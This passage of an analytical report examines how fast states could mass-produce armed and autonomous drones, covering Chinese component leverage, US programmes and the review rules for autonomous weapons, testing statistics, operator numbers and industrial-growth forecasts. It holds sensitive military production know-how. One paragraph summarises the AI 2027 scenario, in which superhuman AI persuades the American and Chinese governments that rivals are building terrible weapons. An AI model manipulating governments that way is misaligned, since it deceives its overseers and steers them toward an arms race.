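That is good evidence that a determined buyer can work around partial controls, but weak evidence about a complete embargo, which China has never imposed. In a war with the United States, China would have no reason to tolerate the intermediaries. The Kyiv Independent reports that Trent Emeneker, who leads the Pentagon team that approves drones for military use, thought China could shut down the drone industry globally "for a year". This is one official's judgment, but it is consistent with the 12 to 18 months that a new motor production line seems to need.

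### What China could build for its own forces

Feldmann and Keselman make by far the boldest estimate. They write that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year and then make a billion armed drones annually, using less than 1% of the country's assembly capacity and less than 5% of its battery output.

They show their calculation only for the United States, and it contains an error. They assume that a drone has ten parts and a car 30,000. American factories build about 10 million cars a year, which takes 300 billion parts. A billion drones would need 10 billion parts, which is about 3% of that total, not approximately 1% as they state. Counting parts is also a crude way to measure capacity, because a car plant needs more than spare workers to start soldering motor wires.

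The paper's battery figure implies that China makes at least 5 terawatt-hours of batteries a year, but the paper gives no source for this. It also gives no estimate for magnets or explosives. At 20 to 60 grams of magnets per drone, a billion drones a year would use 20,000 to 60,000 tonnes, or 7 to 20% of China's 2024 magnet output. At half a kilogram of explosives per drone, they would use 500,000 tonnes of explosives a year.

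A billion is therefore better treated as a rough limit on what Chinese factories could assemble than as a forecast of armed drones. It also doesn't measure how many drones a military could field. No army could train enough pilots for 2.7 million new drones a day, so most would have to be autonomous to be of any use.

Even if the estimate is 100 times too high, China could still make 10 million drones a year, compared with the about 7 million Ukraine planned to make in 2026. That output looks well within reach. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. Chinese factories are close to suppliers of cheap motors, sensors and batteries, and China builds new plants much faster than the West does.

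Known military orders are far smaller. Analysts most often cite an order for almost a million one-way attack drones, for delivery by 2026. The figure comes from Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones*, which quotes one unnamed representative of Poly Technologies, a Chinese arms company. The representative said the company was turning away other customers to meet the order. No public record seems to confirm the contract or any deliveries. If the order is genuine and covers two years, it amounts to about 500,000 drones a year, roughly an eighth of Ukraine's 2025 output.

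ThePrint reports that Zhongwu UAV, a major Chinese producer, can make 200 medium and large drones a year. Car and phone factories would help much less in expanding production of these drones than of smaller ones.

Chinese firms are also selling autonomous drone technology. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) describes a small company, Xuzhou Shuotai, that offers a module with "autonomous target recognition" for a 10-inch FPV drone. The state-owned electronics group CETC claims that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones, and that the drones can finish the mission together even with no signal. These are sellers' claims, and they don't show how well the drones pick targets or whether the Chinese military has bought many of them. If the module works, though, China could fit it to drones that its factories can already make.

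### SkyFoundry, the component loan and other remedies

The US Army wants to make drones and parts in its own depots and arsenals under a programme called SkyFoundry. In October 2025 the Army's vice chief of staff, General James Mingus, promised 10,000 drones a month "by this time next year, if not more", according to DefenseScoop. *Army's initial sprint to produce 10,000 drones a month won't require MILCON* (Schere, 2025) reports that another official gave the end of September 2026 as the target and said the Army would not need new buildings. Defense Daily's *Army Wants SkyFoundry To Manufacture 10,000 Drones Monthly Within A Year* gives a looser deadline of a year after funding arrives and says the drones would help train soldiers.

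No public figure seems to show that SkyFoundry has reached that rate. The Army could already print frames in 2025, but a senior general said motors and other parts were in short supply, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Army Pushes 3D-Printed Drone Production Through SkyFoundry Network* (2025). Ten thousand drones a month would need about 40,000 motors. The Army opened its own motor assembly line at Tobyhanna, Pennsylvania, on 30 June 2026, three months before the earlier deadline. Two of the first motors from the line helped set an endurance record of more than eight and a half hours, according to the Pentagon's contract management agency. The record suggests the motors are good, but it doesn't show how many the depot can make.

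The Pentagon is also offering loans to parts makers. In August 2026 it offered up to $820 million to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama company, to make motors, power and control electronics, and vision systems for its own drones and those of other makers. The U.S. Department of War's *The Office of Strategic Capital Signs $820 Million Conditional Loan Commitment* describes the loan as conditional, and the company must still pass financial, legal and technical checks, though some reports describe the loan as already made. Aviation Today's *DoD Makes Potential $820 Million Loan Commitment To Drone Company* (2026) says loans to more companies are being prepared.

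The sum is about seven times the value of all the drones the Pentagon ordered in the first round of Drone Dominance, so it could make a difference. The announcement gives no date for the first parts. If the company has to build a new factory, which usually takes two years or more in the West, large volumes are unlikely before late 2028. It could start sooner by putting production lines in its existing Huntsville plant.

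Feldmann and Keselman propose going much further, with guaranteed orders worth $25–30 billion over five years. They think American industry could reach a million drones a year after 12 months, 10 million in the third year and 100 million by the fifth. Output would have to roughly triple every year, which is faster than Ukraine has managed in any year since 2023. The budget also looks too small. Steady growth at that rate would produce about 146 million drones in total, leaving at most $205 for each if the government bought them all, and four motors alone would cost $120 at the price they estimate.

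New sources of rare earths will take longest to develop. A Norwegian project that could become Europe's first large source is not expected to operate at full scale until 2030. In 2025, American factories made enough neodymium magnets to meet only about 10% of US demand.

Stockpiling would be quicker. CSIS recommends modest reserves of magnets, carbon fibre and battery materials, enough to keep factories running while other suppliers expand. The magnets for 10 million FPV drones would weigh 200 to 600 tonnes and fit in a single warehouse, but a government would have to buy most of them from China before a crisis began.

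## Software, testing and training: from delivered drones to usable weapons

A state with enough parts and factories would still have to turn delivered drones into weapons its units can use. Engineers have to finish the software, testers have to find out how well it works, and lawyers and, for some weapons, senior officials have to approve the result. Units then have to train operators, maintain the drones and develop tactics. The amount of work depends on the number of models as well as the number of drones, because software written for one model may need changes before it works on another. Ukraine has about 400 types in service, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

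### Software on the drone and above it

CSIS splits the software into two layers. The first runs on the drone and has to navigate without satellite signals, find the target and steer the attack. The second coordinates many drones by combining sensor data, keeping aircraft out of each other's way and giving each one a task.

CSIS's statements about onboard software conflict, probably because it uses two standards. It writes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. It uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone receives a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. A drone that flies to an area and attacks the first tank it recognises does less than that, but is still an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

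Ukraine's coordinating software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas, and it gained functions as units asked for them. In the United States, each service is building its own system, and each drone maker supplies software for its own drones. Replicator ran into this problem, and in May 2026 the Army brought companies to Fort Carson for a sprint to connect their systems. CSIS blames this on the way the Pentagon has organised the work and explicitly rules out a lack of money, talent or industrial capacity. That is a judgment, since CSIS didn't count engineers. If it is right, hiring more engineers would do little until somebody decided which system they should build.

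### The senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research must also approve the first time, and the under secretary who oversees weapons purchases the second. The first review comes after experimentation and prototyping, according to War on the Rocks, so a company can build and fly a prototype without it.

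At the first review, officials mainly check the weapon's design, the test plan and a preliminary legal review. The design must keep the weapon within the time and area its operators intend, or else make it break off the attack or ask for instructions. Before fielding, officials check completed work, including tests under realistic conditions, a finished legal review and adequate training for operators. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

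Many weapons are exempt:

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance, attacking a target a person chose | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while an operator watches | No, because it defends a crewed vessel |
| Similar supervised defences for an uncrewed boat | No, since 2023 |
| Autonomous jammer used against equipment | No, because it is non-lethal |
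| Drone that searches for any tank of a certain model | Yes, twice |
| Terminally guided drone with new software that lets it search | Yes, twice |

The requirement in the last row limits how quickly the US military could convert drones it already owns, because the software update would need both approvals. The directive also forbids commanders from making such a change themselves.

Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know how long a review takes. The directive sets no deadline, and there is no public case to measure. Paul Scharre, a policy analyst quoted by Breaking Defense (2023), said the original 2012 directive required a review without explaining how to start one. In 2019 the Pentagon said no weapon had yet had to undergo a review. Breaking Defense noted that this could mean either that no programme had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review for those that did. By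 2023 officials were declining to discuss particular weapons (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

The review probably did not cause the delays in Replicator or Drone Dominance, because most of the weapons they bought have an operator who chooses or approves the target. It would matter more to a crash programme for weapons that choose their own targets. Even if the deputy secretary waived the review, testing and a separate legal review would still be required. Under a law passed for 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

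### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Hegseth let commanders buy and test small drones themselves, according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*. The change speeds up purchases of simple drones but does not appear to exempt autonomous weapons from the senior review.

The White House memorandum could lead to more changes to the directive, because it ordered a yearly review as well as the update that was due in September 2026. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so Congress may know of a new version that the public has not seen.

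The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the existing review into law, along with criteria for testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a central database of failures and near misses. If Congress passes the draft, a future defense secretary could no longer abolish the review by rewriting a directive. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee evidently doesn't see the review as a way to keep such weapons out of service.

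CSIS proposes extending the directive to the software that assigns targets to drones. This would close a gap, since software that picks targets for 1,000 drones matters more than any one drone, but it would also give reviewers more work.

### Why autonomy is hard to test

Testers can expect a motor to perform much the same in the field as on a bench, but target recognition depends on what the camera sees. For example, testing a drone against 10 kinds of target, in 5 kinds of weather, over 4 kinds of terrain and with 3 levels of jamming would involve 600 combinations, or 18,000 flights if testers flew each one 30 times. The second round of Drone Dominance, which tested piloted drones, included about 81 flights per design.

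Rare mistakes need even more flights. If a drone picks the wrong target with probability p, the chance of seeing no mistake in n independent attacks is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence need that chance to be no more than 0.05, which requires roughly

n = 3 ÷ p

Testers need about 300 attacks without a mistake to show that a drone picks the wrong target less than once in 100 attacks, and about 3,000 to show that it does so less than once in 1,000. After 81 perfect flights, they could only be confident that the error rate was below about 4%.

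Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable, and under the directive, testers are to use it whenever feasible after a software change. But a simulator contains only the conditions that someone thought to include. An enemy will look for conditions that were left out, such as a decoy that the drone mistakes for a tank. Once the enemy finds a decoy that works, he can use it everywhere, and the same drone that made mistakes in 1% of attacks during testing might then make them in most attacks.

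Engineers then have to change the software, and the directive requires testers to check that the change has not damaged any critical safety feature. There seems to be no reliable count of how often Ukrainian units revise their targeting software, though manufacturers there can change a drone's design within weeks. Suppose each version works for eight weeks before the enemy beats it, and testing its replacement takes four. Units would spend a third of the war with software the enemy has already beaten, even if engineers wrote each update instantly. Cutting the tests to one week would reduce that share to a ninth.

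A state in a hurry will therefore be tempted to test in combat, and CSIS thinks Russia is learning from every V2U attack. The United States has more to lose by doing this because it depends on bases in other countries. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that if a drone killed allied soldiers or local civilians, the host country could restrict the use of its bases or airspace. He added that this gives adversaries a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into such mistakes. If he is right, the military could save a few weeks on testing and later lose access to the places it would launch the drones from.

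The Pentagon's capacity to test may also shrink. The Senate draft would make the office for operational testing responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Arms Control Association says the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The White House has ordered standard test methods for AI by early October and a plan that includes a new AI test range, but the range depends on funding from Congress.

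### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The most widely quoted success rates come from CSIS's earlier study of Ukraine's plans for AI-enabled warfare, which gave 10 to 20% for manually flown drones and around 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. With autonomous navigation, crews would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures appear to be estimates from people in the field, not results from a trial that compared similar crews and targets with and without the software.

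The hit rate for piloted drones depends heavily on which missions are counted. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone team in Ukraine, kept his own record and reported in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30% when he included missions that the team had turned down because of bad weather, technical faults or jamming. Terminal guidance could help with some of the jamming but not with problems that prevent a drone from taking off.

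Ukraine's national figures also suggest some caution. On Firsov's estimate of output, units confirmed about one hit for every four FPV drones made in 2026. If guided drones hit 75% of the time and the others 15%, an average of 25% would mean that only about one drone in six had guidance. Either such guidance is still less common than some reports suggest, or it helps less than the CSIS estimate implies. (Drones that crews wreck in training or leave in storage also lower the average.)

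Raising the hit rate would be very valuable even if it stayed well below CSIS's estimate. If it rose from 15% to 45%, making 15,000 hits would take about 33,000 drones instead of 100,000. The number of flights and the work of preparing drones would also fall by two-thirds. Because a person still chooses the target, the United States could field such drones without a senior review.

### The audit of the Navy's robotic systems

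The US Navy had been developing robotic vehicles for decades before the war in Ukraine, but few became regular programmes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, spent more than two years finding out why. It finished a classified report in March 2025 and released a short public version, *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, in June 2026.

The auditors examined how the Navy sets requirements for these systems, funds and buys them, and experiments with them at sea. They also examined whether the official in charge of buying autonomous technology was well placed to succeed. They interviewed more than 200 officials and visited the squadrons and research centres that do most of the work. "Robotic autonomous systems" is a broad category that includes unarmed vessels, so the findings are about the Navy's approach to the technology, with little about any particular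 weapon.

GAO found that senior leaders changed often, and priorities changed with them. The Navy organised its work separately for aircraft, ships and submarines, so robotic systems had to compete for money with the large crewed vessels that each branch wanted. This especially hurt sensors and control software that all three could have used. The Navy also set fixed requirements at the start for its two largest efforts, a big surface vessel and a big underwater vehicle, whereas commercial companies usually build a version, test it with users and then revise the requirements. The Navy had described a better approach in 2021 but had not put it into practice by March 2025.

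GAO made three recommendations to the Navy and one to Congress. The public version of its report leaves out their wording, but the findings support managing all robotic systems as one portfolio, developing them in repeated short cycles and clearly defining the roles of the officials involved. The Navy agreed orally. In December 2025 it opened an office that is supposed to bring together 47 programmes, according to Navy Times. The audit ended before the office opened, so it can't show whether the office works any better.

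The public version of GAO's report does not mention a shortage of engineers, but GAO was not auditing the workforce, so this is only weak evidence that the Navy had enough. The problems GAO did find would have wasted engineers' time, however many the Navy had.

### Training pilots and other operators

FPV pilots usually train for several weeks and then need combat experience to become skilled. The US Army's first advanced course in using small drones as weapons, at Fort Rucker in 2025, lasted three weeks. No army seems to have published how long it trains operators of more autonomous drones.

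Operators should need fewer flying lessons, since software handles the final approach, where a pilot is most likely to lose the signal. But they also have to learn when the software is likely to fail. A pilot may recognise a decoy and turn away, but an operator supervising ten drones has to know beforehand which decoys the software will mistake for targets. The directive requires training on the limits of a weapon's autonomy and how an enemy might exploit them.

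The number of operators needed for 100,000 drones a month depends on whether the army uses the drones steadily or saves them for one attack. For steady use, suppose each operator makes two launches a day on 25 days a month. An operator who flies one drone at a time would use 50 drones a month, and one who controls ten at a time would use 500.

| How the army uses 100,000 drones | Operators at one drone each | Operators at ten drones each |
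|---|---|---|
| Steadily over a month | 2,000 | 200 |
| All at the same moment | 100,000 | 10,000 |

A large army could train 2,000 pilots without much trouble. If an instructor can teach ten people a month, 67 instructors could train them in three months. At that rate, training 100,000 pilots in a year would take more than 800 instructors, most of them experienced pilots whom combat units would not want to lose. Steady use of drones is therefore practical without much autonomy, but a very large simultaneous attack hardly is.

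Pilots are also only part of the crew. CSIS counts three to six people for one FPV strike, including someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. With crews of five, steady use would take 10,000 people. If each operator controlled ten drones and the other four jobs stayed the same, the army would need 8,200 people, or 18% fewer. To save much more, one crew would have to prepare and launch all ten drones, which would mean 20 a day. That might be possible if the drones arrived with their warheads already fitted, which depends more on packaging and safe storage than on AI.

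Maintenance work grows with the number of drones, whether or not they have pilots. If a technician takes ten minutes to unpack a stored drone, install new software and check the battery, updating 100,000 drones takes almost 17,000 hours. Each new version would take about 100 people a month to install, unless the maker designed the drones to accept updates in their boxes.

### Whether autonomy removes the shortage or moves it

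Supporters of autonomy argue that it solves the shortage of operators, because engineers can write software once and copy it to every drone, while a pilot has to fly each one. Sceptics reply that autonomy replaces operators, whom an army can train in weeks, with engineers and testers, who take years to train and whom civilian companies also want to hire.

Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more depends on the scale. If, to use an invented figure, it takes 300 engineers and testers to keep one model's software working as the enemy adapts, the team would save more people than it employs only if the army used more than about 17,000 drones of that model a month. This is because, at steady use, having each operator control ten drones instead of one would save 18 operators for every 1,000 drones used a month. An army that used 100,000 a month would save 1,800 operators, six times the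 size of the software team.

If Ukraine uses 500,000 drones a month across 400 types, the average type accounts for 1,250 a month, which by this arithmetic is far too few to justify its own software team. Guidance modules that fit many types avoid much of the cost of separate teams. A state starting from nothing could also choose a few models and keep them, but the enemy would then have fewer designs to counter.

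In a three-month emergency, a government would do better to train more pilots, because it could not assemble and train a software team in time. Over three years, the software team looks like a much better choice, especially if the army expects to lose many pilots.

AI might reduce the number of engineers needed. The Pentagon introduced procedures for AI-assisted software development in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If AI allowed 100 people to do the work of the hypothetical team of 300, the break-even point would fall below 6,000 drones a month. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because some of those 300 people would run flight tests in rain and jamming, and faster programming would give them more versions to test.

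## Forecasts and models of production growth

The most detailed public forecast suggests that the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped soon. Estimates of how many drones a war over Taiwan would require range from tens of thousands to about a million. A country with a sizable share of world production could therefore build enough airframes for such a war. But the forecast includes civilian drones, and nobody seems to have published one for autonomous weapons.

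Other researchers mostly calculate that production could double every year or so if AI managed it and robots did the work. Ukraine's drone makers have roughly matched that pace since 2023 with human workers, but they are one small industry, and the estimates are for a whole industrial economy.

### Epoch AI's forecast for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière, in their April 2026 study for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025 and that output had been doubling every 33 months. They suppose that this trend continues until the end of 2027, when robots become good enough to do most physical work, commercial demand suddenly jumps, and money stops being a limit. They then ask how high output could be three years later.

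Their first method looks at how much earlier shocks sped up growth. US fighter production, for example, was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before wartime demand arrived and 2.8 afterwards, so growth sped up 2.2 times. They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for "the most comparable cases". The drone forecast then follows in four steps:

1. Doubling every 33 months is an annual multiplier of 2^(12/33), or 1.29.
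2. Two more years at that rate take output from 16 million in 2025 to about 26 million in 2027.
3. Speeding up growth 1.4 to 2.2 times raises the annual multiplier to between 1.8 and 2.8.
4. Three years at those rates multiply output by about 6 to 23, which gives roughly 150 to 600 million drones a year.

The upper end is weakly supported. According to the same study, production of mature products such as drones could double every 10 to 16 months. Three years at that pace would give only about 125 to 320 million.

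Another of its figures, 312 million drones in 2031 without any jump in demand, looks like a running total rather than production for that year. The trend gives about 73 million drones for 2031 alone, and 312 million is close to the number the world would have made in all years up to then.

### The drone case that the range leaves out

The table applies the speed-up from each of the study's main cases to the same starting point of about 26 million drones.

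| Case | Annual multiplier before and after | Speed-up | World drone output, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | | 1.0 | 56 million |
| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 → 1.32 | 1.2 | 95 million |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 → 1.91 | 1.4 | 170 million |
| US and EU artillery shells | 1.0 → 1.7 | 1.7 | 280 million |
| US tanks | 2.57 → 4.47 | 1.7 | 300 million |
| US fighters | 1.25 → 2.8 | 2.2 | 630 million |
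| US synthetic rubber | 1.0 → 4.65 | 4.7 | 5.7 billion |

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out the cases at both ends, rubber and drones. It is sensible to exclude rubber, because that industry started from almost nothing and the result is absurd. Excluding drones is harder to defend, since they are the only case about the product in question. Using the drone speed-up lowers the forecast to about 95 million.

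Ukraine's drone output grew much faster than the factor of 1.32 in the drone case. It multiplied by 2.75 in 2024 and by about 1.8 in 2025. The likely reason is that the case, though labeled "FPV", covers something close to the world total for all drones, since its growth rate after the shock is almost the same as the 1.29 for drones of every kind. On that trend, the world made about 7.5 million drones in 2022, while Ukrainian firms made about 5,000, so even very fast growth in Ukraine would have barely changed the world total at first.

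By 2025 Ukraine and Russia were each making around 4 million drones a year. If the world total of 16 million includes these drones, the two countries made half of the total and account for nearly all the growth since 2022.

An annual growth factor of 1.32 is too low for a state at war, and Ukraine's early rates are too high for an industry that already makes tens of millions of drones. A rough alternative is to project military and other production separately. If military output keeps growing by a factor of 1.75 a year, as Ukraine planned for 2026, and the rest grows by 1.11, the rate before the war, the world would make about 145 million drones in 2030, around 130 million of them military. At $400 each, the military drones would cost about $52 billion a year. That is less than the Pentagon requested for drones and counter-drone defences in 2027, but far more than Ukraine could pay.

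A world total of 100 to 200 million drones looks reasonable, but it is a poor guide to what any one state could make. China supplies about 80% of the world's multirotor drones, and if that share held, all other countries combined would make 20 to 40 million. The forecast also includes camera drones and toys, and it leaves out warheads and software that can find a target.

### Factories, components and workers

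Denain and Rivière's second method is to look for whatever would run out first. The initial delay is the time it takes to build new factories, which is over two years in most Western countries. In China it is usually 10 to 12 months, and six to nine at best. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, their main example, went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months.

They think that drones depend less on new factories than other robots do, because Ukraine started in small workshops and went on to make more than 2 million FPV drones a year. This is fair for a drone that a few people can assemble at a bench, but less convincing for long-range drones like the Geran, which Russia builds in a large dedicated plant.

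They compare the world's output of each component with the number each robot needs. Cameras (7 billion a year), motion sensors (31 billion) and batteries (2 billion kilowatt-hours) are all plentiful. If each drone needs one camera and a quarter of a kilowatt-hour of battery, 200 million drones would use 3% of the cameras and 2.5% of the batteries. At that rate, a billion drones would use 12.5% of the world's battery output, which casts doubt on Feldmann and Keselman's claim that China could make that many with less than 5% of its own.

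The limit on production is much lower for walking robots, because their joints need precision gearboxes called reducers. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million of one common type a year, and a humanoid uses six, so annual production is capped at about 500,000 humanoids. For four-legged robots the cap is about 750,000. An army that wanted millions of armed walking robots would have to wait for gearbox makers to expand. Small drones avoid this problem, since their motors usually turn the propellers directly.

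Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to be the first drone parts to run short. They conclude that 100 to 200 million drones a year seems achievable by the end of 2030, that 300 to 500 million is "ambitious but physically plausible", and that a billion would be hard. Their ceilings assume that robot makers can buy the entire world supply of each part. In a war with China, the United States could not buy China's share, which includes most of the world's supply of motors and magnets.

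Denain and Rivière also estimate the workforce, though only for humanoids. Making 10 million a year would take roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Most of the jobs would not need advanced skills, so companies could train people while building the plants. That fits Russia's experience of staffing the Alabuga drone plant with teenagers and young recruits. Neither figure is a count of the engineers who would design the robots and set up the production lines, and Denain and Rivière assume throughout that enough competent engineers are available.

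### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, drops that assumption. They suppose that AI can do any mental work cheaply and in unlimited quantity, and they expect physical production to then go through three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can watch what they do and advise them step by step. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains: workers become twice as productive, better management triples what firms produce, and the manual workforce doubles as people who lost office jobs to AI join it.

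The tenfold figure looks too high. Some of the first two gains probably overlap, since part of running a firm well is having productive workers. More importantly, better workers still need machines and materials. The American companies that delivered late to Drone Dominance mostly lacked parts, which advice through a headset could not have supplied. Still, a government could try this stage earliest because it needs no new robots. Headset advice could also replace some of the skilled supervisors who are hardest to hire.

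In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could at first double in about a year, and they estimate this in two ways.

The simpler method compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note prints both figures as billions). If all that output were new factories and machines, manufacturing would reproduce its buildings and equipment in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut that time by a factor of two to four.

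The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker would do the work of six, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would require new factories and rushing construction is expensive. They then shorten it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

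Both estimates depend on adjustments that are little more than informed guesses. Their appendix concludes with first doubling times "on the order of a few years", noticeably longer than those in the main text. They call the piece a rough note and say they are not very confident in it.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines double in number in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this doubling time on how fast fruit flies and rats breed. Those breeding rates show that doubling this fast is possible in nature, but they have no bearing on any weapons programme that a government could plan now.

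### Binder's calculation from industry tables

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar answer from much better data. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

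The idea is easiest to see with one industry. Suppose that a stock of machines, K, can make gK of new machines in a year, after replacing the ones that wear out. If all the new machines go into making more, the stock grows as

K(t) = K(0) × e^(gt)

and doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ g months. A real economy has hundreds of industries that need one another's products, so Binder looks for the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together as fast as possible. He assumes full automation but no other new technology. Robots cost $30,000 each, and the factories otherwise use the methods of 2017.

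| Assumption | Growth rate, g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factories keep today's hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Factories run almost round the clock | 0.79 | 11 months |
| People consume half of the output | | 20 months |
| Production methods adapt to robots | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |

The first two rows come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a longer version of Binder's argument, and the last is the central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. The cost of robots has little effect on growth. Even if robots and computing power both cost ten times as much, the economy still doubles in a little over two years. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, so even an expensive robot is a small part of what a factory needs.

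These rates assume an economy already reorganised for growth, which no present economy is. The United States makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal to grow this fast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the change industry by industry while keeping people's consumption at today's level. He uses energy production to represent the whole economy because it is the slowest to expand of the industries that matter. In the model, energy production doubles after 4.3 years if factories keep today's hours and after 2.4 years if they run almost round the clock. Construction delays of a few months lengthen the second figure to about four years. The next doubling takes roughly half as long as the first.

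A simplified version of the model shows how little the starting investment matters. Suppose that an automated sector reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share s of national output, Y, each year. Its capital grows by gK + sY a year. If each dollar of yearly output needs v dollars of capital, the sector matches the old economy after

T = ln(1 + gv ÷ s) ÷ g years.

Binder finds that T is about five years if s is 13%, roughly the share of output that Americans now invest in buildings and equipment. If s is only 0.1%, T is about twelve years. Investing 130 times less money adds only seven years because most of the growth comes from the sector using its own output to expand.

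The most useful result for weapons may be Binder's passing remark that machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small compared with what rapid growth requires. Drones use those products and very little of the economy's energy, so a government could probably expand drone production well before the whole economy had doubled. Binder himself expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, and points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

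However, factories can't make drones while they are making more factories. Suppose capacity doubles each year when a state reinvests everything, and the state can switch to weapons instantly. To have the most weapons on the day a war starts, it should build only factories until 1/g years beforehand, where g is the continuous annual growth rate (about 17 months in this case), and then make only weapons. With three years' warning, this produces about 40% more weapons than making them from the first day. With less than 17 months' warning, building factories first produces fewer. Even if robots did all the work, a short crash programme would therefore have to rely mostly on existing factories.

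### Factory conversions in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which production grows extremely fast. By mid-2028, AI systems far more capable than any person persuade the American and Chinese governments that each other's country is building terrible new weapons. Both governments create special economic zones, waive the usual rules and let the AI plan production. The AI converts existing factories to make robots and instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. Some of the new capacity goes to weapons, but most is used to expand production further.

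The scenario reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, in one year. This is far faster than Denain and Rivière think plausible with human managers. They expect the world to make about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027 and consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible three years later. The comparison is slightly unfair because not all of the scenario's robots would be humanoids, but the gap is still very large.

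In the notes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that converting the economy would go about five times faster than in the Second World War. At that speed, the Willow Run bomber plant would have reached full volume about seven months after the Army's letter of intent. They call the fivefold speedup a reasonable guess but say they are very uncertain.

They also argue that robot factories could reproduce themselves in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tonnes each, or 1.5 million tonnes. Judging by the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tonnes, the plant should weigh well under a million tonnes, so it makes more than its own weight in cars each year. But the plant mostly assembles parts that other companies make, and a fair comparison would add the weight of the steel mills, battery plants and chip factories that supply it. A tonne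 of car is also much easier to make than a tonne of precision machine tools. Binder's tables count every supplier and still give a doubling time of about a year, so the conclusion may be right even though this argument for it is weak.

The dates look less reliable than the growth rate. The scenario describes the single path its authors thought most likely when they wrote it. Their median guesses for when AI would reach human level ranged from 2028 to 2035.

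### Objections to the AI-directed models

The most practical objection, raised by a commenter on Binder's series, is that advanced chip production could limit overall growth because it is very complex and slow to expand however much money goes in. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for slow construction by starting more plants at once. He conceded that he had not studied chips in detail and that his model might obscure the problem by grouping chips with a larger industry. This gap is significant because the AI that is supposed to run the factories needs advanced chips, although a drone's own computer can often use simpler ones.

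Raw materials seem less of a problem. Binder puts mining at about 1% of output, so growth would barely slow even if copper or nickel took two or three times as much equipment to extract. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown about fourfold. One reply in a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* was that materials have not stopped growth before, and that an economy with more labour and machines can also dig more mines. This argument is unconvincing by itself, because mines had decades to keep up with past growth.

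Demand could also limit production growth. Readers of Binder's series pointed out that people do not need a new car every other day. Another reader answered that rival powers could be the customers, since there is no limit to how expensive an arms race can get. The objection has some force for civilian goods but much less for weapons, because what one side needs depends on what the other side has.

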